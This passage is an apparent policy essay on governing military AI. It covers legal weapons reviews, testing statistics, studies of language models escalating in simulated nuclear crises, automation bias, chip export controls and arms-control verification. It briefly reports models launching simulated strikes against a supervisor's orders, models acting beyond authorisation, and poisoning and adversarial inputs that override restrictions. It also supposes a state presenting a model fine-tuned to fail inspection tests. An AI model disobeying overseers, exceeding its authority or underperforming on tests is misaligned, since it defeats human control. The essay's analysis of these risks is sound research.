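A state could review its planning models as a matter of policy without conceding that Article 36 requires it. It could adopt the criteria proposed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. They call the systems they want to regulate autonomous weapons, but their criteria also cover software, such as Maven, in which a learned model advises on lethal force while a person decides.

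### One update, and when a new review is due

Suppose an army adopts a model in January to rank enemy radar sites in a desert campaign. An officer compares each site with satellite images before ordering a strike. In tests on 1,000 old cases with known answers, the model got 950 right.

In February the supplier delivers an update that gets 960 right, up from 950 in January. The army might install it because of that score. But the update could have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If 12 of the new errors involve hospital radio masts that the January version recognised as civilian, the update is worse for the purposes of the law despite its higher score. Testers can discover this only by comparing the versions case by case and separately counting the errors that endanger civilians.

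Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, but doesn't define how much change makes something new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. A full legal review of every monthly update would probably overwhelm the lawyers or become a formality. A workable policy could require tests after every change, but a new legal review only after some changes.

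| Change | Tests | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers, same weights | Short check that answers are unchanged | No |
| New weights, same task, no increase in errors that endanger civilians | Full set | No, but a lawyer confirms the earlier review still applies |
| New weights, same task, more or different errors that endanger civilians | Full set | Yes |
| Same weights, new task or surroundings | New set for that use | Yes |
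| Software acts without the officer's approval | New set for the whole system | Yes |

Because of the hospitals, this policy requires a new legal review of the February update before the army installs it. The army can keep using the January version in the meantime. If officers start using that version to rank sites in a coastal city, the policy requires another review, even though the model's weights have not changed.

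Neural networks can fail in conditions that differ from those they were trained on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that repeatedly adjusting a model to one test setting can make it worse in others, even ones its training data included. An army that reuses the same 1,000 test cases every month therefore risks approving models that have become good mainly at those cases, so it needs to keep some cases secret from the developers and replace them regularly.

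### How many tests are enough?

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 flawless tests, an army can therefore be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below 1%. At 1%, a model that makes 10,000 recommendations a month would get about 100 wrong. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 flawless cases for each version, and 3,000 more for each kind of terrain in which they want the same assurance.

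The calculation also assumes that one answer per case is representative. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with questions about nuclear policy. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis questions, the model advised a state on how far to escalate, choosing from five options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

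The test caused some of the instability, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers. An army could probably get steadier advice by changing that setting, but steadier advice isn't necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

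The wording of the question also affected the models' recommendations. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use significantly more often. DeepSeek had the largest increase, 8.3 percentage points. The identity of the state had a larger effect. Across the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, though part of the gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

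Testers can partly account for how wording changes a model's answers by asking each question in several wordings and reporting the worst answers as well as the average. They can't try every wording an officer might use in a crisis. A system that lets officers choose from a few fixed requests is easier to test than one with an open text box.

### What simulated crises have shown

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models lead eight invented nations through simulated conflicts. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 experiment in which some of twelve newer models launched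 simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), however, reported that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame, so such behaviour depends partly on how people set up the model.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

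The most important result for testing is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, mostly because it held back. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000 (full nuclear war). A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have judged it restrained.

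The games exaggerate the danger in some respects. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, so the models had a reason to escalate. Three games reached full nuclear war, but two of them did so because a rule randomly made actions more extreme than the model had chosen. The games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline.

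Drinkall's experiment is closer to what a weapons review covers. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations, and each nation chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on military targets, on sites with both civilian and military uses, and on purely civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

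| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | About one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About one in three | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | About two in three | 3.47 |

Each simulation involved up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3), so even Llama chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. That rate would still produce many unlawful proposals in a campaign with thousands of targets. The estimated harm from strikes on civilian and mixed-use sites also grew during the conflict, from an average of 16.5 civilian deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test would miss if it stopped after one question.

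None of these experiments measures the error rate of a deployed system. A model on a classified network has different instructions, documents and perhaps weights, and an officer may reject what it proposes. Half the actions on Drinkall's menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and he estimated deaths from only three past attacks for each kind of target. Neither he nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same tasks to human officers, so their results don't show whether the models would do worse than people. However, the models differed considerably from one another under identical conditions. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it could therefore infer little about how Grok would behave from its earlier tests of Claude.

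### How do people treat a model's advice?

An approval rule depends on the officer noticing bad advice and accepting good advice. An officer may instead rely too much on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, or distrust it too soon, which they call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) studied both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a possible military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

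Few of these people were soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, which is encouraging, but they were volunteers who completed a survey in a median of 12 minutes for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove military training caused the difference, and they didn't test how tired officers would behave during a bombing campaign.

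A more accurate model can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and wary officers catch 90, so 10 get through. A better model makes only 20 errors, but officers who trust it catch just 8, so 12 get through. The second model would score better if tested alone, so armies need to test the model and the officers together.

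### What makes approval more than a formality?

Drinkall uses "meaningful human deliberation" to mean an officer's ability to compare a model's proposals critically, with enough time and an understanding of the system's limits. A rule can turn this into conditions an inspector can check.

Time is the easiest to measure. If 12 officers share 480 recommendations over an eight-hour shift, they have 12 minutes for each. If the model produces five times as many for the same officers, they have 2.4 minutes. A rule could cap the number of recommendations per officer, with a separate procedure for air defence. But giving officers enough time is not sufficient if commanders have already accepted a high risk of error. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets from Lavender were probably wrong. They attribute the controversial use of the system to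 the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the model. An officer who reads only its summary can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. A second program is little help if it uses the same database. Anyone who checked the school in Minab against the same outdated map would have confirmed the mistake. Smaller staffs may make independent checks rarer. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, about twenty people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of those 2,000 may have known things about a target that weren't in any database.

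Officers must be able to refuse approval without facing extra work or a worse performance rating. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior, a busy officer will approve more often. An officer will also approve more often if the commander measures performance by the number of targets struck. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove part of the pressure to approve.

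A useful log lets someone check the officer's review later by recording the model's version, the request and the answer, the evidence the officer opened, the time spent and the decision. If officers reject almost no proposals, it could be because the model is very good or because nobody is reading them. Trainers can find out which by adding deliberately wrong proposals during exercises, much as airports insert false images of weapons to test luggage screeners.

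Even a careful officer can review only the actions submitted for approval. Developers reported in 2026 that some models had acted beyond what they were authorised to do, so software outside the model has to block any action that lacks approval.

### People make mistakes too

Defenders of these systems can reply that human judgement is a poor standard of safety. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that always favors human judgement would not have saved the passengers.

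A tested model might well reduce some errors. It can check every proposed target against a list of hospitals and schools equally thoroughly at any hour, provided the list is up to date. This is a good argument for using models to raise objections to a strike, where a false alarm causes delay, but a weaker one for letting them propose targets, where an undetected mistake can kill people.

A fair test compares officers working alone, the model alone, and officers using the model, on the same cases and under the same time pressure. If officers using the model make fewer serious errors than either alone, the approval step is useful. If they do worse than the model alone, as the crew of the Vincennes did, the army should change the training or the screen before it considers removing the officer. Average error rates are not enough for this decision, because a model can repeat one error across hundreds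 of targets in a day, while different officers tend to make different mistakes.

### Can these rules separate permitted from prohibited use?

An electricity company might ask a model to rank ten substations by their importance to the grid, so that it knows which to repair first. An army might send an almost identical request in order to bomb them, and nothing in the model's weights or answer would distinguish the two requests. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that whether an AI system serves as a weapon depends on its capability, the user's intent and the setting, not on the computing power that went into it.

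Testing and approval rules can still separate permitted from prohibited uses within the army, because its inspectors can read the system's logs. If the rule allows a particular version to rank substations for an officer who then checks each one, inspectors can tell from the logs whether an officer checked them or the list went straight to a weapon.

When an approval is vague, it is unclear which uses it covers. If the army approves an office chatbot for "staff work" and an officer pastes in a list of possible targets, the use may be within the rules even though nobody tested the model for it. The army can prevent this by listing the permitted tasks and forbidding all others.

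The armed forces also keep the logs that serve as evidence. An inspector from the same ministry as the commanders may be reluctant to conclude that thousands of approvals were a formality. A foreign government would need those logs to reach its own conclusion, and neither Article 36 nor Directive 3000.09 requires an army to share them.

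## Would separate military models or limits on transfer help?

A foreign government usually can't read an army's logs, but it might learn something about military use if armies ran models that civilians don't have. Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments may need to separate military AI from commercial foundation models, mainly for security. The United States has also tried to limit which countries and companies can obtain advanced chips and, at times, the models trained on them.

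### The case for insulation

In 2024, American policy on dangerous models mostly concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that almost no model had reached. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that armies were already adopting commercial models for surveillance and finding targets, and that the threshold did not cover those uses.

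Part of their case concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on text and images that include people's names, jobs and activities. Information that helps an advertiser choose customers can also help an intelligence service choose people to watch. Researchers have recovered pieces of training data from models' answers, without access to the weights. An enemy could therefore use a country's commercial models to learn about its citizens. American restrictions on selling personal data in bulk to hostile countries did not cover models trained on such data. Methods for deleting a person's record from a trained model don't solve the problem, because the deletion itself can expose the record.

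The effect of removing personal data from a model's training set depends on the enemy. It would hardly affect a major army, which has satellites, intercepted messages and its own files on people, and can use retrieval software to give a model any name missing from the training data. It would do more to hinder an armed group that has a model but no intelligence service, though the group could still search the web.

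The other part of the case is about attacks on the military's own systems. Outsiders can plant misleading material on websites that developers later use for training. Workers paid to label data or rate answers could introduce faults, deliberately or by accident. An attacker can write an input that makes a finished model give wrong answers or ignore its restrictions. Military engineers normally expect a record of everything that went into a system and who worked on it, known as traceability, but developers can't supply one for billions of web pages. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

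The more convincing of the two arguments for separate military models is that an enemy couldn't practise attacks on a model that runs only on a classified network. If an army and the public use the same model, an enemy can buy a subscription and practise on it before attacking the military system. The benefit of separation may be modest, however, because Khlaaf and colleagues also report that attackers can write inputs that work against many models at once.

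They recommend removing personal data from training sets, requiring traceability for military AI, and finding out whether armies could build their own models without commercial sources. They don't claim that such models would work well, and they concede that a military-only model would make the same kinds of mistakes as a commercial one and that anyone who could see its answers might still extract its training data.

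### Would anyone recognise a military model?

Hickey gave a different reason for separate models, that specialised military ones would be easier to distinguish from civilian ones. An inspector who found a model that could recognise missile launchers but not write an email would have little doubt that it was military. Hickey suggested that states could steer development so that military models were less versatile than civilian ones. But developers were making their models ever more general, so he thought limits on weapons platforms were more workable than limits on models.

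Separate military models would help most with checks inside a country. A defence ministry could approve a short list of military models, and an auditor who found any other model on a targeting network would know that someone had broken the rules. A rival government would gain less, because even if it could confirm that an army had a dedicated model, it wouldn't know whether the army was also secretly using civilian ones.

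An army can also convert a civilian model to military use cheaply. Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so pre-training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of the army's own reports would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/15,000 as many. The army would also have to collect and label the reports, which may cost more than the computing, but it would have to do that for a model built from scratch too.

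A military model built from scratch would also be expensive because AI companies now earn their money mainly from civilians. Hickey notes that in an earlier era the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor earned up to 95% of its revenue from the American military or NASA, so its products suited them. A ministry that trained its own model today would have to match what AI companies spend or accept a worse one. It would also stop benefiting automatically from each new generation of civilian models. This reduction in what Hickey calls spillover would reassure a rival but disappoint the military. A government is therefore unlikely to build a separate model alone, and most states couldn't afford to.

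Part of the capability a military would lose by using a separate model is the testing that civilian users provide. A few thousand officers would find fewer faults than the millions of civilians who find them in a commercial model every day, and the officers would probably find them in the middle of their work.

### Does a government version count as separate?

Whether a separate military model helps depends on what the separation is for. A version such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, which runs on classified networks, keeps officers' requests away from the civilian service and gives legal reviewers a specific version to approve. But a government version adapted from a commercial model inherits that model's training data, including anything an attacker planted there, so it doesn't meet the standard that Khlaaf and colleagues propose.

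| Kind of separation | Different weights? | Free of untraceable commercial data? | Recognisable to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model copied to a classified network | No | No | No |
| Government version fine-tuned from a commercial model | Yes | No | No |
| Military model trained from scratch on vetted data | Yes | Yes, if the vetting works | Only with access to the model or its developers |
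| Small model built for one weapon | Yes | Depends on what engineers started from | Often, because the weapon is visible |

Of the options in the table that would change anything, the government version is the easiest to adopt, and it is close to what the Pentagon already buys. It makes little difference to foreign observers because they can't see the model's weights.

### Chips and rented computing power

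The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

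Senator Elissa Slotkin told a hearing in May 2026 that she could not understand that decision. Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael answered that selling older chips might keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology and discourage them from developing their own, according to The Cipher Brief. He called this "a debate" and attributed the decision to the White House.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It changed this position in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Huang had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed,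 a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

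"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 of them would need about eight months to pre-train the 70-billion-weight model in the example above, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could fine-tune the finished model in under half an hour. The threshold therefore seriously hinders training a leading model from scratch but barely hinders adapting one.

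The rule may be revised or struck down. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law gives the department this power. The department earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress, and anyone challenging the rule in court could cite that support.

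Under these controls, a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it wants, although the rule exempts the recommendation software of online shops and social media. Officials don't have to distinguish military from civilian use, so the rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on military use. It is also a coarse tool, as Hickey said of such controls in general, because it restricts a Chinese hospital's supplier as well as the Chinese navy's. It may restrict the navy less, since Hickey expected military systems to run mostly on older kinds of chip.

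Some evidence suggests that the limits slow Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and that one person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay it to early 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing power. These forecasts come mostly from unnamed people at or close to the companies and concern commercial releases, so they don't show what China's armed forces have lost. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks 2027 will show whether Chinese chips can support long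 training runs instead.

### Open weights in military hands

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a model called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. They took a 13-billion-parameter version that anyone could download and fine-tuned it to process intelligence and answer military questions. Their paper described an experiment, and Reuters did not establish that any military unit was using ChatBIT.

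Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use but failed to keep the model from China's army, because the company had no practical way to stop someone who already had the file. Meta said that a single, outdated version of an American model was irrelevant compared with China's own investment in AI. A few days later, it announced that American agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security work.

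Hickey points out that users of open models can also undo the safety training, which makes the models more useful to armies that want to experiment. A government could ban the publication of such models, but civilian researchers and small companies would lose access to them too.

How much an army gives up by using an open model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a broader index of capability, it put the average lag at about three months. Neither estimate is from 2026 or measures military tasks. Michael told senators in May 2026 that the United States led China by six to twelve months, but that compares countries, not open and closed models. A lag of a few months matters little to an army that takes longer than that to install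 a new model, and the Pentagon needed about seven months just to remove Claude.

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule* explains. It would not have affected Llama. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the export classification for model weights. General controls on military technology may still cover a model that a company has fine-tuned for a weapon.

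Khlaaf and colleagues think limits on weights are futile because attackers can copy a model by studying its answers. That seems too strong. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite, describes copying only part of a model, which is much less useful than the whole. Khlaaf and colleagues would rather control the data that supports surveillance and targeting, since US export rules already cover some military data. That would be sensible for a collection of radar signatures but very hard to apply to the general text that commercial models learn from.

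### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means sending many questions to a capable model, collecting the answers and training a smaller model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents in November 2026 and found that the practice had spread from research into industry. Distillation isn't illegal, and it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, according to the Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

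In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has said the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture, not distillation. Michael described the practice to senators as "effectively copying" American models and removing their safeguards, which overstates what distillation can do. The accusations concern commercial developers, so they are evidence about the spread of capability, not about military use.

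By mid-October, American officials had threatened sanctions but had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over distillation, according to the newsletter *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Companies have mostly relied on technical defences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these defences will probably work faster than the chip rules, because developers use distilled answers in the later stages of training, while chips matter most for pre-training.

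The US government can also restrict access to a particular model. In late June 2026, Anthropic said the government had authorised it to let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use its Mythos 5 model. Four days later it said the government had lifted the restrictions, according to AFP's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). Like a developer's own limits on access, such restrictions work only while the developer hosts the model and knows who the customer is.

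### "The LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie think the attention to large models is misplaced, and call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it a mirage. They point out that Ukraine's forces use models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers assembled a dataset called *Zhousidun* for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, and limits on large training runs would not stop either this project or Ukraine's.

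They also argue that officials never defined what the chip rules were supposed to prevent, so limiting the number of operations or the speed of a chip became the goal. When the White House wanted to sell H200s, nobody had to show that the sale wouldn't help China build weapons, and the debate turned to revenue and competitiveness.

Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation by intent and capability. To apply this definition, they would have independent testers measure whether a system could, for example, find military vehicles in poor visibility or break into a practice network. If a cheap system showed a dangerous capability in these tests, the government would adjust its export limits.

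Gupta and Reddie's criticism is persuasive for drones but weaker for intelligence and planning, where armies do use large language models and chip limits could matter. They cite DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developer trained on chips that complied with the export rules, as a sign that the limits are easy to get around. But the developer might have done better with more chips, and the delays reported in November suggest that computing power still matters. Gupta and Reddie accept that it has some relevance.

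The proposed definition of a weaponised system could cover most leading foundation models. It includes any system that can cause harm or give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", even if the developer has no such aim. Gupta and Reddie say this can include intelligence analysis and logistics. They exclude systems that would need substantial retraining, such as a model for monitoring crops, but a leading general model may need only a different request to do military work. The definition would therefore not distinguish a hospital's use of a model from an army's. The tests would also depend on cooperation. An American exporter could be made to submit its model, but a Chinese laboratory that trains a ship-recognition model for its own navy would have no reason to.

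### Visibility or delay

Of the two proposals, only separate military models could make military use more visible. Within one country, auditors could already check whether the military uses separate models. Rivals would also need some assurance that each other's civilian models stayed out of military networks, which is hard to give because those models can be fine-tuned cheaply. Separate models are most practical for weapons, where small specialised models are already common. For planning and intelligence, an army would have to give up the general models it finds most useful.

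Limits on transfer can only slow the spread of capability. A delay can be valuable if a government uses the time to improve its defences or its testing, but the limits don't make it easier to detect a military unit that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few dozen chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The data centres' records could show that a Chinese company is renting thousands of chips in Malaysia, but not whether it is training a shopping assistant or a targeting model. If the limits push that company onto Huawei's chips at home, American officials will lose those records.

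## Could states check that others keep the rules?

States could check fairly well whether others keep some rules on military AI, especially limits on missiles, drones and very large data centres. They have no reliable way to check which model a rival's army runs or what its officers ask the model to do. The evidence is on the army's own computers, and an inspector with enough access to find it would also learn things a rival could use in a war.

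Inspectors might ask for a targeting system's log to confirm that an officer approved every strike. The log would also show the sites the army watches, the sensors that found them and the number of targets its staff can process in a day. A rival could use these details to move its launchers, jam the sensors or plan an attack too large for the staff to handle. If the army blacked out the details, the inspectors couldn't match approvals to strikes. Daley adds that a government has to worry about what a rival with better software might infer from stored inspection data years later.

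### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted close inspection of some of their most sensitive weapons. They agreed to destroy within three years all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

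Under the INF Treaty, inspectors counted missiles, read their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and that the American and Soviet team chiefs both signed the inspection report.

The hardest task was telling the banned SS-20 from the identical-looking SS-25. The two missiles carried different warheads, so experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. Trained people could repeat the measurement and compare the result with an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, but their methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would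 accept.

The treaty's inspections ended on 1 June 2001, 13 years after it took effect, but its ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Officials on both sides had worried that inspectors would use their visits to study other weapons, and a fixed end date limited that risk. After 2001, each government relied on its own intelligence.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, at a range prohibited by the INF Treaty, and in 2017 it said Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied any violation. *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. The alleged violation was the official reason, but BloombergQuint's *Why U.S. May End Reagan Pact on Nukes Aimed at Europe* reports that John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser,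 also called the treaty outdated because it didn't bind China.

Longer inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which inspectors could not determine by looking at it. The American government was also confident that it had detected cheating, but Russia kept the missile despite five years of accusations. An agreement on AI would face the same enforcement problem even if verification worked perfectly.

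### Replacing a model after an inspection

INF inspectors could be sure that a destroyed missile was gone for good, but inspectors can't have the same assurance about deleted software, because it can be reinstalled.

Suppose an agreement allows an army to use one approved model in its targeting system. An inspector can check the model by calculating the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. After the inspector leaves, an engineer can load a different model, then put the approved one back before the next visit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and can be copied in about two minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. The engineer could also keep the approved model and change its instructions or the documents it reads, which wouldn't affect the fingerprint.

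In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a "weak option" unless states can deal with software updates made after an inspection. They suggest that inspectors could leave behind a device that reports any change to the software, or that engineers could build the approved program into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Either would make it harder for an army to fix faults. A reporting device could also cause a false alarm if an army corrected an error just before a conflict, because its rivals might take the alert as proof of cheating.

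A more ambitious version would use chips that run only code approved by an international authority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests approvals could be as specific as permission to run one 70-billion-parameter model on one type of server. If nobody could tamper with the chips, this would prevent a state from swapping in an unapproved model in an afternoon, but it wouldn't restrict what officers ask the approved one.

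### Hickey's four remedies

Following the example of the INF Treaty, Hickey proposed four ways to make military uses of foundation models easier to distinguish from civilian ones.

Hickey would start with red lines, meaning agreed bans on narrow, dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The INF Treaty was possible because the United States and the Soviet Union both thought medium-range missiles were destabilising, and in 2024 he saw no such consensus between the United States and China about AI. Testers can prove that a model has a banned ability by getting the model to use it, but failing to do so doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because a different request or a little fine-tuning might bring it out.

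Hickey's second remedy is for states to share information about what their models can do. He proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under his version, states would test each other's models with set tasks and with red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Allies would probably go first, since their forces already need to work together.

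Mutual testing could give allies good evidence about a shared model's faults, but rivals would learn much less from it. A surveillance aircraft photographs whatever is on the ground, whereas a state being tested chooses which copy of its model to present. It could, for example, present a copy fine-tuned to fail at finding submarines and keep the better one. Even if the state presented the copy its military uses, rivals would learn what the model can do but not how the military uses it.

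Some accurate test results would be dangerous to share. Hickey gives the example of a model that can track mobile nuclear launchers. The model's owner would want to hide this ability, because the country with the launchers might fear a surprise attack on them. Test questions can also reveal information, since a tester who asks about a particular radar shows an interest in it.

The third remedy is for states to monitor each other with their own satellites and sensors, and to use foundation models to sort the results. Hickey considers this probably the most promising of the four, though he found little research on it. To fake an empty missile base, a state would have to make the photographs, heat readings and radio signals all agree. Better analysis could reveal a new data centre or an unusual movement of launchers, but states would still need spies or intercepted messages to learn which program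 chose the launchers' targets.

Finally, states could limit the weapons platforms that might carry a model, such as missiles and drones. This option is the closest of the four to the INF Treaty, because inspectors can count platforms. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, which would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads. But such a ban would also make armies give up remotely piloted drones that nobody objected to. Limits on platforms also would not cover models used for intelligence and planning.

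### Four rules for one targeting system

What inspectors need depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the army with the 70-billion-parameter model had to follow each of these rules in turn.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| No foundation model in targeting | A full list of the software on every targeting network, and a way to detect changes | Run the model on an office computer and type its suggestions into the targeting system |
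| No strike without recorded human approval | Logs that nobody can alter, and an independent count of strikes | Generate approvals automatically, or have officers click without reading |
| No foundation model aboard a given missile type | Access to the missile's computer and communications | Use a very small model, or change the software after the visit |
| No training run above a declared size | Chip counts, power use and computing records from large sites | Train at a hidden site, or divide the run among several sites |

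Although a ban on foundation models in targeting is the simplest rule to state, it is the hardest to check. Inspectors would need access to every network where officers discuss targets, including some of the most secret, and few armies would allow that to an ally, let alone an enemy. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a model that summarises drone footage for a targeting officer counts as part of targeting.

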